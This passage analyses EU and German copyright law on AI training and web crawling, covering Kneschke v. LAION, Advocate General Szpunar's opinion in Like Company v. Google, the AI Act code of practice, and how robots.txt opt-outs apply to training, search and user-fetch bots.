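The best-known ruling on what counts as machine-readable came after Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a German non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a public dataset for AI research. The website that carried the picture had a page of restrictions, in ordinary English, that prohibited the use of automated programs and bots.

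In 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the court also thought the opt-out, written in English, was machine-readable.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on December 10, 2025, but disagreed with the lower court about the opt-out. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that the judges relied on the German legislature's aim that automated processes should be able to run automatically. Kneschke hadn't shown that software could process the opt-out's English text in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy. heise online's *AI Training* adds that the owner must provide a machine-readable reservation and the company that mines the work must prove that it complied.

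The date leaves owners some hope for plain-language refusals. Software in 2021 could easily find the word "bots" on a page but would have struggled to work out what the page prohibited. A language model can do this today, so a court could reach a different result about a copy made in 2026. Courts elsewhere have also taken different views, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*:

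| Court | Date | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | No single technical standard, but automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in a publicly accessible web policy can be enough |
| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg | December 2025 | A reservation that software could act on at the time of copying |

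Neither the Amsterdam case nor the Danish one involved AI training. The format of robots.txt should satisfy all three courts, because programs have read such files automatically since 1994. An owner who has refused mining only in the site's terms of use would be wise to refuse it in robots.txt too.

The second part of the Hamburg ruling could cause publishers more trouble, because the judges held that LAION could use the research exception and that even a valid reservation wouldn't have helped Kneschke. The exception applied even though AI companies might train on the dataset, because, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains, those companies had no decisive influence on LAION. A newspaper could therefore refuse mining and still find its articles in a dataset that a research group had lawfully assembled. But the ruling covers only building the dataset. A company that copies the articles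 again for commercial training needs its own legal ground, and the newspaper can argue that its reservation still applies.

HLC's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

### Like Company v. Google

The first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court is mainly about chatbot answers. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which earns money from advertising. It accuses Google of training Gemini on its articles and repeating them to users between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, which the 2019 directive created to cover online uses of news publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

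Its main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), someone asked Gemini to summarize the article. Gemini described a 25-metre-long pool and criticism from environmentalists, neither of which was in the article.

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, published an opinion. The judges often follow such opinions but don't have to. Digital Policy Alert still listed the case as under deliberation in late November.

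In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) argues that the court shouldn't answer the Hungarian judges' questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles and training isn't an "online use" of a news publication. He discusses the questions anyway but warns that some of his views on them are provisional. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarizes his view that the mining exception generally permits training.

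According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German trade article written with AI assistance, developers may not copy from obviously illegal sources or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar lists robots.txt as a common way to opt out and specifically includes Google-Extended. A clause in a site's terms could also be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it. This position is more favourable to owners than the Hamburg appeal ruling.

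Szpunar's acceptance of Google-Extended matters because a newspaper that disallows it still lets Googlebot copy every article for search. On his view, an owner can evidently reserve the right to train without blocking the crawler from the page. This also supports the shared training token announced in October, which works the same way.

**On answers**, Szpunar considers fetching an article to write a response an online use, so the press publishers' right applies. Publishers don't own the facts, however. A chatbot copies a publication in the relevant sense in either of two situations:

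- It got the article unlawfully, in particular by circumventing an effective technical measure such as a paywall.
- Its answer recognizably reuses the article's wording or way of telling the story, to the point where the user no longer needs to read the original.

If answers about a publication do the second of these systematically, the company also makes the publication available to the public, which needs separate permission. The company is responsible for such uses if they are inherent to its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against them.

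The dolphin summary probably fails this test. It harmed Like Company in another way, by attributing invented details to its article, but the press publishers' right doesn't remedy that.

Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles on the open web implicitly licenses chatbots to reuse them. In his view, the many sites that have no rules for AI bots have not consented to reuse, although a company doesn't need consent if it only repeats facts.

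In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) argue against the publishers that paraphrased summaries using only very short extracts fall outside the press publishers' right. Szpunar accepts that anyone may use facts but thinks a close paraphrase can still infringe. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, although no competition authority has found that they can. The low use of Google's AI opt-out gives some support to this objection.

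### What AI companies have promised in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to show that they comply.

A presentation by W3C (2025), the web standards organization, quotes the code's two commitments about refusals. Signatories promise to use crawlers that "read and follow instructions" in robots.txt, including later versions of the protocol, and to follow "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". W3C reads the second commitment as an indirect reference to AIPREF and to its own TDMRep, a format for reserving text and data mining rights. The quoted passages name neither, which leaves companies some room to decide which protocols are appropriate.

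Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it didn't make the copyright promises. Both companies still have to follow the AI Act itself.

The signatures don't oblige OpenAI to make ChatGPT-User obey robots.txt. The AI Act's copyright duty covers opt-outs from text and data mining, and OpenAI can argue that fetching a page for a user isn't mining.

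Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* adds that the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. These penalties apply to companies that provide models, not to a group like LAION that only publishes a dataset.

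A public regulator therefore backs a refusal in the EU, but not in the US. But the regulator also has to find out whether a company complied. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar suggests that owners use the public summaries of training data that the Act requires. A summary may show that a developer used a newspaper's site, but not whether it copied the articles before or after the refusal, or got them from someone else's collection.

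The AI Act's preamble extends the copyright duty to models trained outside the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it can, because copyright law normally applies country by country. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, reports that the Commission has consulted on opt-out protocols, aiming to move from "machine-readable" refusals to signals that others can verify.

### How the law applies to the three jobs

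In the US, Stein's reasoning applies equally to all three kinds of bot, because none of them needs to read robots.txt to get a page. The EU answers depend on what the bot does:

| Question under EU law | Likely answer | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Can an owner use robots.txt to reserve rights against training? | Yes | Well supported, but the Court of Justice hasn't ruled |
| Does a reservation stop mining by a qualifying research organization? | No | Settled by the directive; who qualifies is disputed |
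| Does a rule for GPTBot alone reserve rights against other companies? | Probably not | Argued |
| Does the exception cover a search crawler's copy? | Possibly for analysis, but not for showing the text | Argued |
| Is a user fetch mining? | Probably not | Argued |

**Training.** If a newspaper's robots.txt disallows only GPTBot, no rule applies to another company's crawler, which may fetch everything. The newspaper could argue that its rule shows a general objection to training. But a reservation must be express, and under the Amsterdam court's approach automated systems must be able to detect it. A rule addressed to one company does not communicate that objection well to others.

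A wildcard rule reaches more companies but also blocks search crawlers that have no group of their own. The shared training token avoids this because it specifies the use. If a court decides that any competent crawler can recognize the token, the reservation might even bind companies that haven't agreed to honor it. This is untested, and the argument will be stronger once the token is widely used.

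A company can keep copies made under the exception for as long as it needs them for text and data mining. A newspaper that refuses training today may therefore have no claim over a copy made last year.

Building a search index fits the directive's broad definition of mining fairly well, because it involves analyzing pages automatically to generate information about them. The mining exception covers copying but not making a work available to the public, so a search engine that shows long passages of an article needs another legal ground, even if its crawler copied the article lawfully.

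A newspaper that allows OAI-SearchBot but disallows GPTBot has let OpenAI copy an article for search but reserved its rights over training. If OpenAI then copied the text from its search index into a training set, the newspaper could argue that this was a new copy for a purpose it had refused. That would give OpenAI's promise to keep the article out of training some legal force in Europe. No reported ruling has tested this argument.

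The European Copyright Society's comment on *Like Company* points out that when an assistant retrieves a page to answer a user's question, the model generally doesn't learn from it. That makes the retrieval look less like text and data mining than training does. But the assistant does use an automated technique to analyze text and produce information, so the retrieval could still fit the definition of mining.

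Website owners wouldn't necessarily gain if courts decided that these fetches weren't mining. Article 4 then wouldn't permit the company to copy the page, but the newspaper's reservation under that article would have no effect either. The result would depend on other rules, such as Szpunar's two tests for chatbot answers.

A rule against Claude-User or ChatGPT-User in robots.txt is probably too weak to meet the first of those tests. Szpunar's condition is an *effective* technical measure, and a file that any program can ignore is unlikely to qualify, for much the same reason that it failed in New York. The newspaper has a much better argument if it blocks the fetcher at its server and the company gets the article by posing as a browser.
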